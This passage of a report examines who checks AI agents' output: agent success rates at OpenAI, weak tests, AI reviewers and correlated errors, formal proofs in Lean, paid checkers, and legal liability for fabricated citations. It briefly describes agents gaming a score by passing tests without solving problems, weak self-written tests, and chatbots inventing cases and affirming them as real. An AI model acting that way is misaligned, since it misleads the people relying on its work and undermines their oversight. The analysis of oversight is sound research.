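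Some of the other 54% of the shorter tasks succeeded after a person stepped in. An earlier report from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives an idea of how often this happens.

Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The researchers evidently watched closely enough to notice many problems before the agent finished.

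OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task in the September report had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This method is reasonable for measuring progress, but it can't reveal an error nobody has noticed. If a researcher misses a subtle mistake in an agent's experiment, thanks the agent and moves on, a classifier that reads the conversation could easily count the task as a success.

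How much this matters depends on how often agents fail. Let $s$ be the share of tasks that the agent gets right and $c$ the share of failures that the researcher catches. If she never rejects good work, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

$$w = \frac{(1-s)(1-c)}{s+(1-s)(1-c)}$$

The next table uses OpenAI's estimates for $s$ and assumes that the researcher catches 80% of failures, which is an invented figure.

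| Task | Agent finishes unaided | Accepted results that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% | 5% |
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% | 19% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% | 27% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% | 38% |

These are upper limits for a researcher this careful, because the calculation assumes that whenever an agent couldn't finish a task alone, its work looked finished anyway. Many failures are obvious, such as when the program crashes or the agent asks for help. But the same person, checking equally well, can end up with very different error rates depending on what she delegates. She would need to know the agent's success rate for each kind of task to judge how carefully to read its work, and few employers have measured this as OpenAI has.

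At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it. For more than two thirds of researchers, the average daily peak was at least four agents running at once. Like the participants in the cockpit experiments, these researchers have to divide their attention, but they can usually read the results later.

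The researchers still think the agents are well worth having. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, though, some complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. The agents also seem to have reduced the help some specialists need to give colleagues. OpenAI reported in September that attendance had fallen at sessions that several teams held to help colleagues with failing experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. By contrast, engineers at the company that Ranganathan and Ye studied had to give colleagues more informal help because of AI.

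Running several agents at once is less common outside OpenAI, but no longer rare. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that more than 10% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who aren't software developers. Many of these newer users presumably can't read the code an agent writes, so they have to judge it by whether the result looks right.

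Some errors are found only after release. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from one of its models, many with versions that a computer can check. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Mathematicians anywhere could look for mistakes in those manuscripts, but when an agent writes code that stays inside a company, only the company's staff and software can read it. Customers can report only the errors that affect them.

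## Automated checkers and newly paid reviewers, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's researchers still have to judge their agents' work, but that may change. The edit checks of the 1970s could test a date's format but couldn't read a contract, which an AI system can now do, often for a few dollars. If machines can do the checking as well as the work, or if companies hire a new class of specialists to check it, then the history of typists and card verifiers is a poor guide to what will happen with agents.

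### Tests and rules

Programmers already leave a lot of checking to automated tests. Rerunning a test takes almost no effort, so a bug it has caught once is unlikely to come back unnoticed. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

METR (2026) looked at how often AI-written changes that pass their tests are good enough to use. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 such contributions and would have rejected about half of those that had passed. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their work after feedback. Maintainers also reject code that works but is hard to read, so not all of the rejected changes had bugs.

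A rough calculation suggests what share of unacceptable changes the tests caught. Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 changes pass, and maintainers would reject half of those. Then 30 unacceptable changes got through. If the 40 that failed were all unacceptable too, the tests caught 40 of the 70 unacceptable changes, or 57%. The true figure would be lower if the tests also failed some acceptable changes. OpenAI notes that this happens, because people often wrote a project's tests to confirm one particular solution.

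Tests are weaker evidence that code works when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that coding agents write tests and use the results while they work on a repair, which makes those tests harder to distinguish from an independent final check. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' fixes for slow code. Only one fix in nine included a test of speed, and in most of the merged fixes the tests also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests can't show that the fix worked, though they may show that it broke nothing else. Running each new test on the old code as well would expose the problem with almost no extra work.

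### A second model as reviewer

An AI reviewer can find problems that nobody thought to write a test for. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested this on known bugs from 98 open-source projects. They traced each bug to the change that introduced it, restored the project to that point, and asked an AI agent to review the change without telling it there was a bug. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of 1,000 cases, while a model from five months earlier found 47.7%. A review by the best agent took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

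Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the project accepted the change, and the rest came to light later. So the study's figure of 50% for human reviewers reflects how the researchers chose the bugs, and it doesn't show that AI reviews better than people. It's more telling that the agent found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had let through. If people keep catching their half and the agent adds 64.2% of the rest, together they find

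$$0.5 + 0.5\times0.642 \approx 0.82$$

This result strongly supports adding AI review to human review, but only if people still read as carefully after an AI has reviewed the work, which may not be true. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

On one large company's private code, the agents' results were up to 25.5% lower. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the company's code. To find the rest, a reviewer had to look at other files, know more about the project or run the program. Office work is probably more like the company's code in this respect. For example, a contract can look sound and still contain a price that the client rejected by phone last week.

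Somebody also has to read the reviewer's comments, and the best agent wrote about six per change. Every change in the experiment contained a bug. If only one in ten did, and the agent wrote as many comments on the changes without bugs, then for each bug found a company would pay about $41 in AI costs and its programmers would have to read more than 80 comments. The study doesn't report how many comments were wrong. If most were, programmers could easily start dismissing them unread, as happened with drug alerts.

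Studies of other reviewers, many of them older, found lower rates. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026), AI reviewers identified about 40% of the issues. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best reviewer found about a third of known defects. One commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged the product by whether its comments made sense would greatly overestimate how much it catches.

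### Why two models miss the same errors

An AI reviewer is most useful when it finds errors the first model missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 tutorials, scripts and pieces of code that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small, and the records of the same-model reviews don't include the model's original output.

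Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. According to Song, it covers more than 350 models, and on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a question with four options would agree a third of the time. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more than a third of the time.

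As with Panko's students, an extra reviewer is less useful when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If two AI reviewers each miss 28% of errors independently, about 8% of errors get past both. If the second misses 70% of the errors the first missed, about 20% get past both.

Changing supplier may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that AI judges from different companies are about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and another kind of AI judge tend to be wrong in the same places. Shared training is one possible reason, but the judges may also all read the instructions too literally, or miss unwritten conventions that a new employee would miss too.

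The information a reviewer has also matters. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes AI judges that couldn't see the material the work was supposed to follow. When a system revised its work in response to such a judge, the work got worse in two of three sets of tasks and didn't clearly change in the third. In the shop's refund example, a reviewer that sees only the code can't know that the discount should follow the prices. Giving it the shop's policy would probably help more than adding another reviewer.

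### Seventeen million lines of proof

Mathematicians can check proofs by machine without relying on an AI model's judgement. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. The proof's author writes the theorem and every step as code, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules.

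On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean. At five seconds a line, a person reading full time would need nearly 12 years to get through it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, on four grounds:

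1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

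Computers did all of this except the first item. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that one independent kernel accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. Sutherland used Claude Code to run these checks. Claude had also helped to find the proof, but this overlap is not worrying because the kernels determined whether the proof was valid and other people could repeat the runs.

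Formal proof catches practically all errors of logic. The kernels that check proofs can have bugs, and Lean's has had one, which is a good reason to use several. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. If someone enters it in Lean using "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean would never accept a proof of that, so the author would notice. But if a mistake made the theorem easier to prove, for instance by adding an assumption, Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

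People then have to read the statement, which can be long. In October the company Axiom announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups. Xena reports that it rests on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that the code did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

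### How much office work has a specification?

Formal proof helps most when the statement to be proved is much shorter than the work it covers and people agree on what it should say. Some office work, such as payroll, tax and invoicing, fits this description because it follows written rules, and a company that states a rule precisely can use it for thousands of transactions.

The refund program shows how easy it is to state too little. Suppose the shop asks for a proof that the refunds on all the items in an order add up to what the customer paid. The coat and scarf cost $80 after the discount. Under the correct rule, the refunds are $48 and $32. The agent's faulty code refunds $50 and $30, which also comes to $80, so it would pass. To rule it out, the shop has to specify the refund for each item:

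$$\text{refund} = \text{price}\times\left(1-\frac{\text{discount}}{\text{total price}}\right)$$

Checking the code against the formula is fairly easy once someone has written the formula down. The hard part was knowing the shop's rule, which a person had to supply.

A proof also doesn't show that the facts entered into a program are true. A payroll program can be provably correct and still underpay someone whose manager entered the wrong hours, much as rekeying a card couldn't correct a wrong price on the order form. A memo recommending a supplier can't be proved correct as a whole, but parts of it can be checked precisely, such as whether the prices match the quotes and the totals add up. AI may make such checks easier to write, so the share of office work that has them will probably grow. For most letters, reports and plans, though, a person or an AI reviewer with the weaknesses described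 above will still have to judge whether the work serves its purpose.

### Translators who correct machines

Companies could also pay people to check AI output. Translators have done this for years. They call it post-editing, and it involves comparing a machine's draft with the original text and correcting it. In a 2013 experiment by Spence Green, Jeffrey Heer and Christopher Manning, professionals translating from English into Arabic, French and German worked faster and produced better translations when they corrected a machine's draft than when they started from scratch. Antonio Toral found in 2019 that post-edited texts used simpler language than translations made without a machine's draft and stayed closer to the patterns of the original, which matters more in a novel than in a manual.

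So paid checking can work well, but it hasn't been good for translators' incomes. Agencies usually pay less per word for post-editing than for translation. A hypothetical translator who writes 400 words an hour at 10 cents a word earns $40. At 6 cents a word for post-editing, she has to edit about 670 words an hour to earn the same, and she earns less if she reads more carefully. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to answer. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that machine translation had led to about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs in the United States between 2010 and 2023.

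Many machine translations never reach a post-editor. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* cites a finding that machines had translated more than half the sentences in a large collection of multilingual web text. Nobody would have paid a translator for most of those pages, and a rough translation may be better than none. But the amount of text that needs checking can grow much faster than the number of people paid to check it.

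### Checkers out of the customer's sight

Some companies do pay for checking but don't tell the customer. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri called this "ghost work" in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. One of their examples is an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard. The software can't match his new photograph with the one on file, so it sends both to a contractor in India, who has moments to decide whether they show the same man. If she says no, he can't work, and neither of them knows that the other exists.

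AI companies also hire contractors to rate chatbots' answers. In September 2025 the *Guardian* described people who did this for Google through a supplier. One said the time allowed for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Google uses such ratings to measure how well its systems work in general. The ratings may improve later answers, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine today shouldn't assume a contractor has checked the reply.

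*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that companies can't outsource checking to generic reviewers when the stakes are high, because outsiders don't know enough about the context. That is right for a supplier recommendation or a legal strategy, but less convincing when the checker can compare the work with a source. The medical transcriptionists in the study by Zhou and colleagues didn't know the patients, but they had the recordings and caught most of the software's serious errors.

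The number of people who now check AI output for a living is hard to estimate. The US government's standard list of occupations, last revised in 2018, includes proofreaders but has no separate entry for people who review AI work. In the Danish survey, accountants, teachers and other people who already had jobs took on the new checking tasks. This looks more like managers taking over their own typing than like the creation of a separate checking job, such as card verifier.

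### When a firm will pay for a check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini and colleagues set out when it makes sense to hire a checker. They write the cost of checking a task as

$$c_H = w\times\frac{t_{fb}}{S}$$

where $w$ is the expert's wage, $t_{fb}$ is the time it takes for the outcome to show whether the work was right, and $S$ is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds and a bad investment only after years, so the investment is far more expensive to check. A firm pays for the check only if $c_H$ is below its budget, which depends on how much of the damage from an error the firm would have to bear. They expect companies to hire expert checkers in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, where mistakes are costly to whoever makes them, and to go without where the harm falls on other people.

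In a simpler version with invented numbers, one output in 20 is wrong, each missed error causes a $5,000 loss, and the firm bears a fifth of that loss. A specialist charges $50 per output and catches 80% of the errors. The table shows what the specialist's check is worth with and without an AI reviewer that has already removed 72% of the errors.

| Situation | Worth to everyone affected | Worth to the firm |
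| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI reviewer | $200 | $40 |
| AI reviewer first | $56 | $11 |
| AI reviewer first, and the specialist catches only half of what is left | $35 | $7 |

Without an AI reviewer, the specialist is well worth her $50, but the firm won't hire her unless it bears at least a quarter of the damage. Adding an AI reviewer makes her check barely worthwhile even if the firm bears all the damage, and not worthwhile if the remaining errors are mostly hard ones. Edit checks similarly weakened the case for keying cards twice. The result would be different if the remaining errors were also the most expensive ones, as they may well be in medicine or law.

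Catalini and colleagues also expect expert checkers to become scarcer. People learn to check work by doing it, and the paper cites evidence that in occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to other workers. But the jump from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months suggests that some checking is quickly getting easier. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) also predicts that better evaluation tools will help where checking is difficult only because nobody has invested in them.

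Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives a reason to doubt that people are always better off when every firm spends more on checking its AI agents. In the paper's model, an agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and raising a score its owner doesn't care about, for example by passing a test without solving the problem. This lowers the owner's profit, and the owner can pay for checks that discourage it. When all firms pay for checks, their agents do more useful work, the firms want more employees to go with it, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, which restores some of the agents' incentive to chase the score.

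Even in Pinter's model, firms can make people better off by moving a little spending from AI capacity to checking. The objection also applies only to agents that pursue something other than their owner's profit. A change in wages won't make an agent less likely to use last year's price list by mistake.

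## Whom law and contracts make responsible for checking, 2023 to 2026

A firm has more reason to pay for checking when it bears the cost of errors. Courts, contracts and legislation can create this incentive by making someone responsible for the work. But that person may not have the time, information or skill to find the errors.

### Lawyers who sign without reading

In March 2023 two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz had done the research for their client, an airline passenger. Peter LoDuca signed the document because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them and told the court, but Schwartz and LoDuca took more than two months to admit what had happened. Judge Kevin Castel fined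 the two men and their firm $5,000.

Schwartz had the means to check. His firm's legal database had limited access to federal cases, but he knew of free websites where he could look up a decision by its citation. He had searched for one of the cases and failed to find it. He also asked ChatGPT, which was not an independent source, whether the case was real, and it answered that it was. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. But Rule 11 of the federal court rules requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before presenting a legal argument, and neither lawyer had done so.

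The leading case of 2026 is *LNU v. Blanche*, from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Mike Singh Sethi, an immigration lawyer, signed briefs written by law graduates who weren't yet licensed. His firm banned AI and told the graduates to check their citations, but Sethi and his colleague William Rounds didn't normally recheck them. One brief cited two cases that don't exist. The government's lawyers didn't point this out, and Rounds noticed only while preparing for the hearing. He and Sethi then blamed typing errors. Their clients won, but the court fined the two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them for six months, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*.

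The Ninth Circuit held that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, however it was written. The rule makes good practical sense. Judges can't see how a brief was made, so they rely on the signature as a promise that someone has reviewed it. They also need someone they can discipline, and they can't suspend a chatbot. And if lawyers could blame a subordinate or a program, they could easily escape responsibility for their work by delegating it.

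The duty takes time, though. If a brief cites 25 cases, confirming that they all exist might take 25 minutes. Reading enough of each case to see whether it supports the argument might take 15 minutes, or more than six hours in total. The court expects the signer to do this reading personally. Sethi and Rounds have since hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief, which makes that lawyer a dedicated checker, but Sethi will still have to read the cases himself if he keeps signing the briefs.

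Courts sometimes take a lack of time into account, but a lawyer who receives a brief late still has the duty to check it or refuse to sign. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware lawyer who received a brief from his colleagues at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two.

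### What the American Bar Association advises

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organisation, issued Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' use of generative AI (GAI) in July 2024. The opinion isn't binding, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form. Those rules require lawyers to be competent, and the ABA reasons that relying uncritically on an AI tool can lead to bad advice. How much checking a lawyer must do "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by the legal-data company Vaquill (2026). Managers must also set clear policies on using GAI.

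The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts themselves and found them accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read all the rest. This is sensible if the remaining contracts resemble the ones she tested. Lawyers have less room to sample in court filings, because judges expect every citation to be right.

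The opinion also lets a lawyer who bills by the hour charge for the 15 minutes she spends instructing the tool and the time she spends reviewing its draft, but not for the hours it saved her. So she is paid for checking, unlike most users of AI. A lawyer on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not she checks.

### Whether sanctions have worked

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. He generally counts a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*), so the database omits fake citations that nobody noticed.

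The fine in the Avianca case made news around the world, but other lawyers still filed fake citations. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. Lawyers also used AI much more over this period, so the share of AI-assisted filings with fake citations may have fallen. In February 2026, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem was "getting worse—not better".

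The number of cases per quarter now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had only 117 for the fourth quarter when Robert spoke to him, but the quarter was little more than half over and recent decisions may take a while to reach him. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

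Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could test his explanation. Both groups benefit from better models, but only lawyers can lose their licences. If the number of cases involving lawyers fell much faster, that would suggest sanctions had helped, though lawyers may also have better tools.

Fines alone are a weak deterrent. Only 158 of the 587 entries for US lawyers had a dollar figure, and the median was $3,000. At $300 an hour, a lawyer on a fixed fee saves about $1,875 of her time by not reading the 25 cases. If a $3,000 fine were the only penalty, checking would save her money only if skipping it carried more than a 62% chance of being fined. Lawyers probably worry more about suspension, lost clients and bad publicity. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed invented citations, and the judge removed all four lawyers from the case, according to the law firm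 Steptoe.

Some judges also make the sender pay for the recipient's checking. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found his false citations. In the 60-minute example, a sender had reason to check only if they bore at least 60% of the recipient's loss. An order like this can shift much of the loss to the sender, but only after somebody has caught the error.

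Having plenty of money doesn't guarantee that work gets checked either. freeCodeCamp (2026), a programming-education site, reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known US law firms, filed an AI-drafted brief in April with more than 40 false citations. The opposing lawyers found them. The firm could presumably have afforded to have someone look up the cases.

People without lawyers are in a much worse position because, although they can look up whether a case exists, most have no training in judging whether it supports their argument. They account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count, or 59%. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted by Willison, says it's no wonder that they turn to cheap AI tools when they can't afford a lawyer.

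The remaining errors may also be harder to find. The Ninth Circuit thinks that misdescribed real cases could be more dangerous than invented ones, because spotting them takes close reading. It cites tests from 2024 in which AI research tools from the legal publishers Westlaw and Lexis gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The tools have probably improved since. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that newer models cite more cases, including less familiar ones that take longer to verify. So checking a brief could take more work even if the number of fake cases keeps falling.

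Courts disagree about whether a new rule would help ensure that lawyers check AI-written text. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered making lawyers certify that a person had checked any such text, but dropped the idea in 2024 because existing rules already required accurate filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule in another court under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. A certificate may remind a lawyer to check, but she can sign it without reading the cases.

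### An airline's chatbot and a consultant's report

When a company's chatbot misleads a customer, the company may have to pay. Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page stating that the airline didn't give this discount after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him C$812, including interest and fees.

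Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. That seems right, because the airline wrote the policy and could check the chatbot's answers against it once for every customer.

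The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a company is held liable only if customers complain. Suppose an airline's chatbot misleads 1,000 people who lose C$650 each, and five of them go to a tribunal and get the same total award as Moffatt. The airline pays about C$4,000, while its customers have lost C$650,000. The compensation gives the airline little reason to fix the chatbot, though it may still do so to avoid bad publicity.

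The party responsible under a contract can likewise be different from the person who does the checking. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of the price of a A$440,000 report for the Australian government. According to Willison, Deloitte had admitted using generative AI to help produce the report, which contained several errors. Deloitte had been paid to get the report right, and the department that commissioned it had published it, but Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors. He noticed that the report attributed a book he had never heard of to a professor whose work he knew.

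Deloitte and the department both had the staff and money to look up the report's references. Rudge had the expertise, but nobody had asked him to check anything. Clients can't count on a reader like him, especially for reports they never publish. Craig Hale (2026), in TechRadar, describes a similar problem at KPMG, whose report about AI contained a lot of material invented by AI.

### What AI companies' terms require of users

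AI companies use their terms of service to make users responsible for checking. Under OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, users must evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate, and should not treat it as a sole source of truth. Anthropic's commercial terms leave business customers to decide whether output suits their purpose and where a person should review it.

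Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms extend this to agents. They make users responsible for actions the service takes on their instructions, and warn that these actions may contain errors or differ from what users intended. The terms also state that users should not rely on outputs or actions without independently confirming their accuracy.

That advice is reasonable for someone who asks for a summary of a document she has in front of her. But many people ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, and confirming it can mean doing the research they hoped to avoid. Checking can also come too late when an agent acts for the user, who may not see an email until the agent has sent it.

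The terms also limit how much a user can recover. OpenAI's terms cap its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Someone who pays $20 a month and loses $5,000 because of a wrong answer could recover at most $240. Consumer law overrides such limits in some countries. A practical argument for a cap is that a company charging $20 a month couldn't insure every decision its customers make.

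AI companies accept some risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to defend business customers against certain claims that the output infringes copyright. They could make a similar promise about narrow factual errors they can prevent, such as citations to cases that don't exist, but their general terms leave the risk of those errors with the user.

### Who must oversee high-risk AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act (2024) divides responsibility for checking between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Its oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. They do not cover most chatbot drafting or coding agents.

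Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The table applies Article 14's main requirements to a hypothetical recruiter whose software ranks applicants.

| What the overseer must be able to do | The recruiter's case |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | She knows that it often ranks people with career breaks too low |
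| Stay aware of automation bias | She doesn't treat a high rank as evidence that someone is qualified |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 is a percentile or a probability |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can interview someone whom the software ranked last |
| Intervene or stop the system | She can switch the ranking off |

Laws rarely name automation bias, and doing so at least makes clear to providers that having a person at the screen isn't enough. But if Parasuraman and Manzey are right, knowing about the bias won't prevent it.

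For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. As with keying a punched card twice, an unclear source, such as a blurred photograph, can mislead both people.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The article doesn't explicitly require that overseers have enough time, though "support" could be read to include it. A well-trained recruiter with full authority who has to review 400 applications in an eight-hour day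 has 72 seconds for each. Neither of the two articles explicitly requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, which is the kind of evidence Green wanted from governments.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Because of the delay, there is no experience yet of how well the rules work.

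### User, employer or developer

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. For AI errors, that could be the user, the employer or the developer.

The user knows what the work is for and can refuse to pass it on. A lawyer who understands her client's case is well placed to notice a citation that doesn't fit it. Responsibility also makes people more careful, as Skitka and colleagues found. But if her employer gives her ten minutes to check what would take six hours to read, she bears the sanction for her employer's decision, which is what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone."

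The employer sets the workload, chooses the tools and keeps much of the money they save. Making it pay for errors gives it a reason to allow enough time for checking. But courts can see whether an employer had a policy more easily than how much time people had. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a law firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. One of its lawyers filed a document containing quotations that didn't exist. When he learned of this, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalize the firm, even though he chaired its AI subcommittee. If a policy and a training course are enough to protect an employer, it has less reason to pay for checking. Holding employers liable for the result, as the tribunal did with Air Canada, avoids this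 problem but could be harsh on a small firm that took reasonable care.

A developer can sometimes prevent an error for all its users at once. If 100,000 lawyers each spend ten minutes a week checking that cited cases exist, they spend nearly 17,000 hours a week in total. A program could save most of that time by looking up every citation before showing it. The developer also has more data than any single customer on how often its system fails. But the developer doesn't know each customer's business. In the refund example, it couldn't have known that the shop splits discounts in proportion to price. If it had to pay for every mistake of that kind, it might charge much more or refuse to let agents handle refunds.

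It makes sense to divide responsibility by type of error. A developer that sells a legal research tool could be responsible for cases the tool makes up, and the lawyer for whether a real case supports her argument. If her firm didn't give her time to read the case, the firm should share the penalty. The Avianca judge did something close to this when he held the law firm liable along with its two lawyers, but OpenAI wasn't a party.
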